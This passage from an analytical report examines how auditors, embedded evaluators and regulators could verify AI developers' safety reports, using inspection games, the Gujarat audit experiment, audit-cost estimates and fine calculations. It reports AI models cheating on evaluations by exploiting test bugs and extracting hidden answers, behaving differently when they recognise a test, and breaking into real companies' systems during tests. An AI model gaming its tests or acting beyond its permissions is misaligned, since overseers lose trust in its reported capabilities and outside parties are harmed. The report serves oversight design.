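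The government can't tell thorough auditors from superficial ones, so it can't simply pay for quality. It can pay a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company an auditor catches, which Bova and colleagues call an adversarial incentive. Or it can pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back if the auditor failed to catch an unsafe company, which they call a vigilant incentive. The auditor's average earnings also depend on the companies:

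| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, superficial auditor | Vigilant payment, thorough auditor | Vigilant payment, superficial auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Companies that watch their auditors end up in the last row. Under the bounty, a thorough auditor deters them from skipping safety work, so it catches nobody and can't recover its costs. It then becomes superficial, and the companies go back to skipping safety work. A larger bounty doesn't help, because an auditor that deters everyone never collects it. The vigilant payment rewards a thorough auditor for deterrence, and many auditors in the simulations become thorough under it. Adding a bounty to the vigilant payment weakens its effect.

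The vigilant payment works only if it exceeds the extra cost of thorough work, which is 1 here, and a thorough audit is good enough to change what companies do. The government must also find out about the violations that auditors miss, as it always does in the model. If it learned of only a third of them, a superficial auditor would keep the payment two-thirds of the time, and the payment would have to exceed 3 to make thorough work worthwhile.

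Even when these conditions hold, some auditors remain superficial. If companies have become safe out of habit, as in the first row, a superficial auditor earns more than a thorough one, so auditors become less thorough and unsafe behaviour can return. A payment above about 2.8 would make thorough work worthwhile even when every company is unsafe. Bova and colleagues warn that payments this high also lead to strict audits where the risks are low, which slows companies down for little benefit.

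Their most awkward result for AI is that the effect is weaker in a market of ten companies than in one of fifty. The violation in their model is also careless development, which may eventually cause a visible accident. A false statement in a safety report could go unnoticed for years, so a government that judged its auditors by accidents would often pay bad ones.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

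The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied a scheme under which highly polluting plants submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analysing the required samples, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of them.

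The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions and lasted two years. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers and the state regulator changed four things:

1. A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
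4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges repeated some readings there too, without the auditors' knowledge. They found that the auditors had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

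Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. A survey about six months after the last audits showed that the plants had also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut it most, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

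The experiment made all four changes at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If a regulator only raised the fee, a plant could still pay the auditor on the side. If it only repeated some readings, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win the next contract. If it only assigned auditors at random, an auditor whose fee was too low couldn't afford to do the work.

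The accuracy pay is close to a vigilant incentive. An auditor earned the same whether a plant was clean or dirty, and lost money only if its readings were wrong. Repeat visits also gave the regulator evidence of a bad audit within weeks, so it didn't have to wait for environmental damage to reveal one.

### Auditing the auditors

Repeating a sample of an auditor's work is an inspection game in which the auditor is the inspectee. The auditor violates the rules by signing off a check that it skipped or falsified. The break-even rate from the basic game also applies here, so if re-checks are perfectly reliable, Gujarat's 20% re-check rate deters an auditor that would lose at least four times as much from exposure as it would gain from cheating.

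The accuracy pay alone didn't meet this condition. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the pay scale put at most 17,500 rupees per audit at stake. Auditors probably also feared losing their certificates or their places in the scheme, as Duflo and colleagues suggest. A loss of 104,000 rupees, a little more than the fees for two audits, would have been enough.

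Suppose private firms audit 12 AI safety reports a year and check three claims in each, or 36 claims in total. If a firm gains 1 by approving a claim it didn't check and loses 9 if exposed, a public agency needs to re-check only four of the 36 to deter this. If a re-check exposes half of bad audits, the agency needs to re-check eight. A small public staff could therefore supervise many private auditors, which matters when specialists are scarce.

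As with developers' reports, the agency should announce the odds that a claim will be re-checked, but draw the claims only after the auditors have signed their findings and handed over their working papers. The agency also needs re-checkers who don't compete for the auditors' clients. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the re-checks were certified for a different category of plant, so they would never audit the plants they revisited.

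Re-checks can also raise false alarms about honest auditors. The Gujarat pay formula averaged the differences between audits and re-checks over several air and water pollutants before ranking the auditors, and an AI agency could do the same by judging a firm on many claims together. The agency would have more trouble with judgements, such as whether an auditor was too lenient in calling a safeguard adequate, because two auditors might reasonably disagree.

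Duflo and colleagues mention another way to test an auditor, from a 2012 theoretical paper by Rahman. The auditor's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. An AI agency could arrange with a developer to weaken a safeguard in a test copy of a model. The agency could then measure how often the auditor catches a violation that is certainly there, without anyone having to discover a real one.

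### Auditors hired by the developer

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. The strongest argument for this arrangement is that it can start quickly. Developers have the money, and they will share secrets more readily with a firm they have picked. OpenAI adds that outside assessors protect a company from confirming its own beliefs. A developer that wants customers to trust its reports also has a reason to hire a strict auditor, since customers would give little weight to approval from a lenient one.

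But this last reason holds only if readers can tell a strict auditor from a lenient one and care about the difference. In Gujarat, plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed the audits were unreliable. Plants kept buying cheap audits because the law required them to file one, and the regulator's review was mostly a formality. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

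Anthropic has an agreement of this kind with Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. It also reports an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties. A firm of Accenture's size is unlikely to depend on one client's fees, but it could lose the joint business as well as the audit fee.

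### Evaluators inside the company

The agreement with Accenture is part of a broader pledge. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had begun to receive such access. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR* reports that six METR employees take part, and that Anthropic can request redactions in predefined categories but doesn't intend to block publication. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although developers give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

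In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot with no fee. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, rules on each request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It controls the rest of its report, and will list the requests OpenAI refused and give the full version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's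 reply to similar criticism, which was that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The best argument for embedding is that someone inside the company can notice a test result missing from the safety report, which checking a sample of the report's claims can't reveal. An unpaid evaluator has no fee to protect, but it still has an interest in keeping its access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will probably write up the pilot while OpenAI is deciding how much access to give it next. In the basic game, losing access has the same effect as losing a client. Transluce's plan to publish refusals helps, because shutting out a critic would then hurt OpenAI's public reputation.

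Embedded evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, a problem that evaluators can do little about.

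Redactions make it harder to audit the evaluators themselves. In November, METR published a separate study that found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company's heavy redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work, but argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster. A public agency with the right to read the unredacted study could repeat part of the analysis without publishing the secrets.

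### Public and international inspectors

A public inspector has no client to lose, and a law can give it a right of access that no company can withdraw. The inspector can also commit to an audit rule. An international inspectorate would have a further advantage if governments came to rely on each other's safety reports, because each might suspect the others' agencies of protecting their own companies.

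Public inspectors have conflicting incentives too. They need budgets from politicians who may want the industry to grow, and an international body would need money and cooperation from the governments it might embarrass. They also struggle to hire. Haven (2024) noted in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that leading researchers in private companies could earn close to $1 million a year, far more than a government agency usually pays. Gujarat's courts created the private audits in 1996 because the state's own inspections seemed to have failed. Bova and colleagues find that when the risks are uncertain, private auditors with vigilant incentives balance safety against needless restrictions better than direct regulation does, provided that the government watches the auditors.

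A scheme based on the Gujarat design could have developers pay a levy into a common pool. A public agency would use the pool to hire and assign private or non-profit auditors, and the agency's own specialists would re-check a few of their findings. No auditor would then depend on the company it was examining for its next job.

With so few qualified auditors, a random draw would have only a small pool. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Striking off one of the few competent firms would also harm the agency's own programme, so auditors might not believe the threat. Holding back part of each fee until the re-checks were complete would be a smaller penalty, but the agency could use it without striking off a competent firm.

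## What an AI inspector can detect

An auditor with good incentives still can't deter a developer if its audits miss too many violations. However often the auditor checks, the developer expects to gain from a violation if the probability that an audit detects it, 1−β, is below d/(b + d), where d is the developer's gain from an undetected violation and b is its loss if caught. This threshold is a third if the loss is twice the gain, and half if they are equal.

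At a plutonium plant, an inspector can calculate the detection probability from the errors of the instruments. No one has measured the detection probability for AI safety reports. Whether it could reach a third or a half depends on which of the nuclear inspector's tools have counterparts in AI and what kind of claim the inspector is checking.

### What replaces the plutonium balance

The accounts at a plutonium plant have to balance, within measurement error. Test results have no required total, so a developer can delete a bad score without having to change anything else in the report.

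Computing power is the closest AI equivalent to the nuclear material that safeguards inspectors account for. A developer has a limited number of chips, and each chip spends its time training models, testing them, serving customers or standing idle. Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which auditors track how the developer used this time and look for activity it didn't disclose.

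Suppose a developer's chips can perform 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 3.2 × 10²⁷ a year, and the accounts have a standard error of 1%. The formula Miller used for reprocessing plants gives 3.29 × 1% of the total, or about 10²⁶ operations, as the smallest hidden use that an annual balance would reveal with 95% probability. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the balance could reveal a secret training run large enough to fall under the law.

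Compute accounting could not reveal a secret test. If a test makes a model write a billion tokens (fragments of words) at 10¹² operations each, it uses 10²¹ operations, about 1/32,000 of the standard error in the accounts. These figures are invented, but no plausible improvement in the accounts would make such a test detectable.

A developer could also record a secret training run as customer traffic, or rent chips through another company, much as a state might build an undeclared plant. Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting technically challenging and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to largely trust the company's figures.

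The other nuclear tools have counterparts of varying quality:

| Nuclear safeguards | Nearest counterpart in AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Material balance | Compute accounts | Too coarse to reveal a missing test |
| Inspector's own measurement | Rerunning a test | The developer supplies the model |
| Seals and cameras | File fingerprints and tamper-evident logs | They don't show whether the original records were true |
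| Samples of material | Random samples of logs, statistical signatures of a model | A signature identifies a model without showing what it can do |
| Significant quantity | None | Each developer sets its own danger thresholds |

An inspector that depends on the developer for access to a model can be prevented from using an otherwise good test. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to find a way around the safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not run the tests needed to verify the final version. It therefore had no chance of detecting a false claim about that version, however skilled its experts were.

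The IAEA works out its sample sizes from a significant quantity, but an AI inspector has no agreed figure for how far a developer must misstate a hacking score before it matters. The developers' own thresholds are a poor substitute. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. This was cautious, but it left an inspector no clear threshold to measure against.

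### Test scores

Safety reports contain test scores, descriptions of what the company did, and judgements about risk. Test scores seem the easiest to check, because someone else can rerun the test.

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, and the result depended on how it scored the cheating:

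| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Even if everyone agreed on the scoring, the range in the top row would make a false figure hard to detect. On a logarithmic scale, 5 to 40 hours corresponds to a standard error of about 0.53. Suppose a developer reports half the time horizon it measured, and an inspector measures the model again with equal precision on new tasks. The difference between the two measurements has a standard error of 0.75, and halving the figure shifts it by 0.69. With a 5% false-alarm probability, the inspector detects the lie 24%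 of the time. The developer would have to understate the figure by a factor of 3.4 before the chance of detection reached 50%.

The inspector could do better by rerunning the developer's own tasks, because both results would then reflect the same mix of easy and hard problems. But the developer chose those tasks and may have picked ones that make the model look weak. Evaluations also vary in precision. In an earlier evaluation, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes. If that is also a 95% range, the inspector would have a 50% chance of detecting that a developer had understated the time horizon by a factor of 2.5.

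The scoring rule gives a developer an easier way to mislead. A company that wanted GPT-5.6 Sol to look less capable could report 11.3 hours and truthfully say it had followed METR's standard method. An inspector who repeated the test would get a similar figure and find nothing false. Regulators could narrow this loophole by requiring developers to report the result under every reasonable way of scoring cheating.

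Cheating may be a smaller problem for some newer models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its tests 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan used different tests from METR, so its figures don't show what METR would now find, but they suggest that an inspector can't assume the same error for every developer's scores.

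Anthropic warned in a paper of 13 November 2026 that a model's test results can change with the order of the answer options or with a switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so even a score that an inspector can reproduce may not reflect how the model behaves in ordinary use.

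Developers also make simple mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave wrong figures for a test of how the models handle impossible programming tasks. Anthropic published the right figures in another document on 5 August 2025 and corrected the card on 2 September. An inspector who had checked the card in June would have found a real discrepancy, but no sign that anyone had meant to deceive.

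The law may protect such mistakes. California's ban on false or misleading statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. The inspector must therefore both find the false figure and show that the developer had no reasonable basis for it. Suppose that reruns expose 60% of false figures and the inspector can prove bad faith in half of those cases. The effective detection probability is then 30%, which is too low to deter a developer that stands to lose twice its gain. The inspector can't raise it by alleging bad faith on weaker evidence, because a mistaken allegation does so much harm to everyone involved.

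### Descriptions of what the company did

A developer may state in its report that it tested every version before release, or that it kept certain information out of training. An inspector can't go back and observe whether this happened, but it can look at the records.

An inspector can sometimes detect a problem from a small sample of records. Many developers try not to reward or punish a model for its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because doing so could teach it to hide bad intentions. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed this reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time, so a developer that had promised never to do this would have broken its promise without knowing it.

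Redwood Research, a safety research group, estimates in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that someone who knew what to look for would probably have found the error by examining 100 random samples. The error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance that none of 100 random episodes would contain it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. But an earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so 100 random samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected sample.

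An inspector with accurate logs may check a claim about a widespread practice more reliably than it can check a test score. Rare exceptions are harder to detect. If a manager skipped the safety review for one urgent release, a random sample of reviews would probably miss it, so the inspector would have to start from a list of releases and ask for the review of each.

The logs also have to be complete. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a set from tests that also had internet access. According to Anthropic's later assessment, staff came across that set in August while assembling material for METR and found a fourth incident in it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

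Nobody has suggested that Anthropic hid the fourth incident, but an inspector who sampled only from the transcripts Anthropic had identified would have been satisfied with the first search, because the missing set wasn't among them. The company found the gap because an outsider asked for the records. Inspection games leave out this benefit of inspection, because in these models the inspectee already knows what it has done.

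### Judgements

Anthropic concluded in its April 2026 risk report that the overall risk from its models was "very low, but higher than for previous models". No measurement could contradict this judgment, and two honest experts could disagree about it after reading the same evidence. An inspector could therefore show that the judgment was dishonest only by finding proof that the company didn't believe it, such as an internal message. If no such proof existed, or the inspector couldn't see it, the probability of detection would be close to zero, and audits could not deter the company from lying, however frequent they were.

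Anthropic changed its judgement of its July incidents even though the basic facts stayed the same. At first it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After closer analysis, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on the model's own words.

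Disputes can also arise over what a company has promised. OpenAI's safety framework calls for extra safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to guard against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said it was "activating the associated safeguards". The watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that the company had not put the required safeguards in place, and its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the release as a case of evading the rules. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI had set out a narrower reading in the model's safety report.

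An inspector who knew every fact about GPT-5.3-Codex would still have had to decide what the framework meant. To settle the meaning beforehand, a regulator could require a developer to attach conditions to each verdict. For example, the risk might count as low only if the model scores below a stated level with its safeguards switched off and if monitors catch a stated share of planted attacks. The inspector could then test these conditions. The developer could still choose weak ones, but outsiders could see and criticise them before anything went wrong.

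### Results that the report leaves out

Checking the claims in a report can't reveal a test that the developer ran but didn't mention, just as checks on declared material missed Iraq's undeclared programme before 1991. The Additional Protocol that followed gives inspectors access to undeclared sites and to information about research, uranium production and nuclear-related trade, and lets them take environmental samples.

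Undeclared activity sometimes shows up in the declared material. In 1992 inspectors noticed that North Korea's material didn't match its declarations. The IAEA asked to look further and North Korea refused, which was also informative. An AI inspector could look for similar inconsistencies, such as results in a company's test software that are missing from the report, or a contractor's invoice for an experiment that the report doesn't describe.

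Outsiders usually have no such leads. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in late 2025, its system card mentioned no safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the company might have run tests without publishing the results, and that outsiders could not tell. A regulator could remove this ambiguity by requiring every developer to report, for each test on a published list, whether it ran the test and what it found. A developer that left out a test would then be in breach, and one that wanted to hide a bad result would have to lie in writing.

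A fixed list doesn't cover tests that a developer invents, which may be the most revealing. For these, the regulator could require developers to register each test of a dangerous capability with a third party before running it. A registered test with no reported result would stand out, though a developer could still run a test without registering it.

Employees are the most likely source of information about unregistered tests. Suppose ten people know about a hidden result and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which is higher than the chance of detection by rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol in the earlier example. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 10%. A careful company would also tell fewer people, which would lower it further.

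Former employees don't necessarily reveal what an inspector misses. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published an essay criticising the company's culture and the pace of its releases. The passages quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* don't identify a false or missing result in any report. He may not have known of one, or he may have been bound by confidentiality.

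To guard against omissions at the highest assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, random samples of logs, comparisons between a company's public and private documents, and protected channels and bounties for whistleblowers. They also propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors do in comparable cases. This rule takes little effort to apply and would deal with a developer that opened its records selectively.

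### Access and dependence

The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues define differ mainly in how much the auditors can see:

| Level | Length | Typical access | What auditors could expose | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documents | Any intentional concealment |
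| 2 | Months | Samples of test and training logs, compute records, staff interviews | Cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | The model's internals and any system, process or decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring systems, collusion among several parties |
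| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, small hidden runs, selective disclosure | Entirely new methods of evasion |

These are expert judgements about what each kind of audit could achieve, and nobody has tested them by planting false claims in a report. If they are right, a level 1 audit has almost no chance of exposing a developer that plans its deception, and level 2 is the lowest level at which a developer that reported only its favourable results would run a real risk of being caught.

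METR had some unusually good access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied a version without the usual safeguards and let METR read the model's raw chain of thought. But METR's own measurement was unreliable, so its judgment that the model was not far beyond its rivals relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR understood that the company would check only for confidential information, and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In an inspection game, a violation counts as detected only if the inspector can report it. If a developer would block half of the findings that hurt it, the detection probability is half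 what it would be if the auditor could report them all.

A prosecutor can investigate a company without its permission. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026. In November he sued the company, making the still unproven allegations that its safety promises were deceptive and that its lack of transparency had hidden the full extent of its violations. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the company's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports.

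The subpoena followed a public accident in July, when OpenAI's models hacked into another company. A false claim that led to no accident would probably not have prompted a subpoena. An inspector would have a similar power over reports drawn at random only if a legislature granted it in advance.

Deeper audits also cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. At those prices, an agency could buy six level 1 audits for roughly the price of two or three at level 2. The six would probably find more honest mistakes, but only the level 2 audits should worry a developer that had deliberately left out its bad results.

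## Penalties, gains and the number of audits needed

An agency that knows how often its audits expose a false claim still has to decide how many audits to carry out. It can calculate this from the break-even rate in the basic game once it has monetary values for the developer's gain d from an undetected false claim and loss b from a detected one. Legislators have now fixed part of b. Developers don't publish d, so an inspector has to estimate it from what a truthful report would have cost the company.

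### Fines and audit duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has by far the largest fines. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and to restrict access to them. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the power to fine model providers took effect on time (Legal 500, 2026, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*). The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A misleading answer to such a request can also lead to a fine.

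The American laws are milder. California, New York and Illinois impose their heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states.

| Measure | Largest fine | Checks on the developer |
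|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | The Commission can evaluate models |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No required audit |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | A state office assesses large developers every year |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
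| White House accord | None | An external auditor hired by the company |

New York's fines were originally going to be $10 million and $30 million, but an amendment cut them (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The state's attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, according to Government Technology, and the new office is part of the Department of Financial Services. The office can also write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so the depth of its assessments may depend partly on what it decides to require.

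Neither California nor New York has an equivalent of Illinois's audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines compliance with a section that includes a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so on paper the auditor has to consider whether a safety report is true. But the Act doesn't specify how many claims to test, and most of what it requires in the audit report concerns procedures and internal controls.

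The Act gives the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid note-taking and copying. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would disqualify a firm.

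A developer that skipped the audit would face a fine of at most $1 million the first time. Brundage and colleagues think a level 2 audit, the shallowest kind that might catch a developer reporting only its favourable results, would cost at least about that much.

Congress could still change these duties. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would originally have stopped states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress had still not passed a comprehensive federal law on 2 December, when Keith (2026) reported on a debate about whether it should override the states, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

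### A developer with a turnover of $40 billion

The figures in this example are illustrative and don't describe a real company. A developer has a worldwide turnover of $40 billion, so the EU can fine it up to $1.2 billion. Its tests have revealed a problem that would delay a new model by two months. The model should earn a profit of $300 million a month, so concealing the problem is worth $0.6 billion. An audit has a 50% chance of exposing the false report, and a developer that is caught loses the gain and pays the full fine. The break-even audit rate is then

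p = 0.6 / (0.5 × (1.2 + 0.6)) = 2/3.

The agency has to audit two of every three reports. If six such developers each file four reports a year, it has to audit 16 of the 24.

If the gain exceeds $1.2 billion, no audit rate deters the developer. With a gain of $1.5 billion, it would make $150 million on average by lying even if the agency audited every report.

The result depends on the developer losing its gain when an audit exposes the false report. By then, the model may have been on sale for months. If the developer keeps the $0.6 billion and pays the $1.2 billion fine, it is only $0.6 billion worse off, and the agency has to audit all 24 reports. A regulator that can recover the profit as well as fine the company needs a third fewer audits. Auditing before release would also work, because the developer would not yet have earned anything from the false report.

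The 3% is also a maximum. If the Commission usually imposed a third of it, the developer would gain at least $100 million on average by lying, however many audits it faced. Even a 100% audit rate would deter lying only if the fine were at least $0.6 billion, half the maximum.

Rapid growth weakens the fine further, because the Act bases it on the previous year's turnover. Suppose the developer's sales have since doubled to $80 billion and the profit from the new model has doubled too. Concealment is now worth $1.2 billion but the largest fine is unchanged, so the agency has to audit every report instead of two in three.

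The American fines are too small to deter the developer, which takes in $1 million every 13 minutes. If the chance of detection is 50%, a $1 million fine deters only gains of up to $1 million, and New York's original $10 million fine would have deterred gains of up to $10 million. The cut in New York's fines therefore made almost no difference to a developer that could gain $0.6 billion by lying. A $1 million fine could deter it only if an audit were certain and had a 99.8% chance of exposing the lie.

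The number of audits falls quickly as the loss grows. The table assumes that detection is 50% and that the developer forfeits its gain when caught:

| Loss when caught | Gain of $0.1 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, one state's first fine | Can't deter | Can't deter | Can't deter | Can't deter |
| $0.4 billion, a third of the EU maximum | 10 audits | Can't deter | Can't deter | Can't deter |
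| $1.2 billion, the EU maximum | 4 | 16 | 24 | Can't deter |
| $2.4 billion, the EU maximum and equal lost sales | 2 | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| $6.2 billion, the EU maximum and $5 billion of market value | 1 | 5 | 8 | 12 |

These audit numbers hold only if the agency commits to them. An agency free to change them would respond to heavier fines by auditing less, which is the paradox of penalties.

Raising the maximum fine would reduce the number of audits needed, but it would also increase the expected cost to honest developers, because some of them will be fined by mistake. At 10% of turnover, the fine in the example would be $4 billion, and seven audits would be enough instead of 16. Suppose the agency wrongly fines 2% of the honest reports it audits. At a 3% maximum and the break-even audit rate, the expected cost to an honest developer is $16 million per report. At a 10% maximum it is about $21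 million, and a single wrongful fine could be $4 billion. Some companies might delay releasing their models in Europe or not release them there at all.

### Losses that the law doesn't set

In the table's last row, investors value the developer at $500 billion and lower that value by 1% when they learn of the lie. The $5 billion loss is four times the largest fine. Anyone who thinks existing penalties are enough is probably counting on losses of this kind, and under the White House accord a developer faces no others.

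Investors can also increase the gain from hiding a danger. If truthfully reporting a serious danger would cut the same company's value by a quarter of 1%, hiding it is worth $1.25 billion for that reason alone, which is more than the fine can deter at 50% detection.

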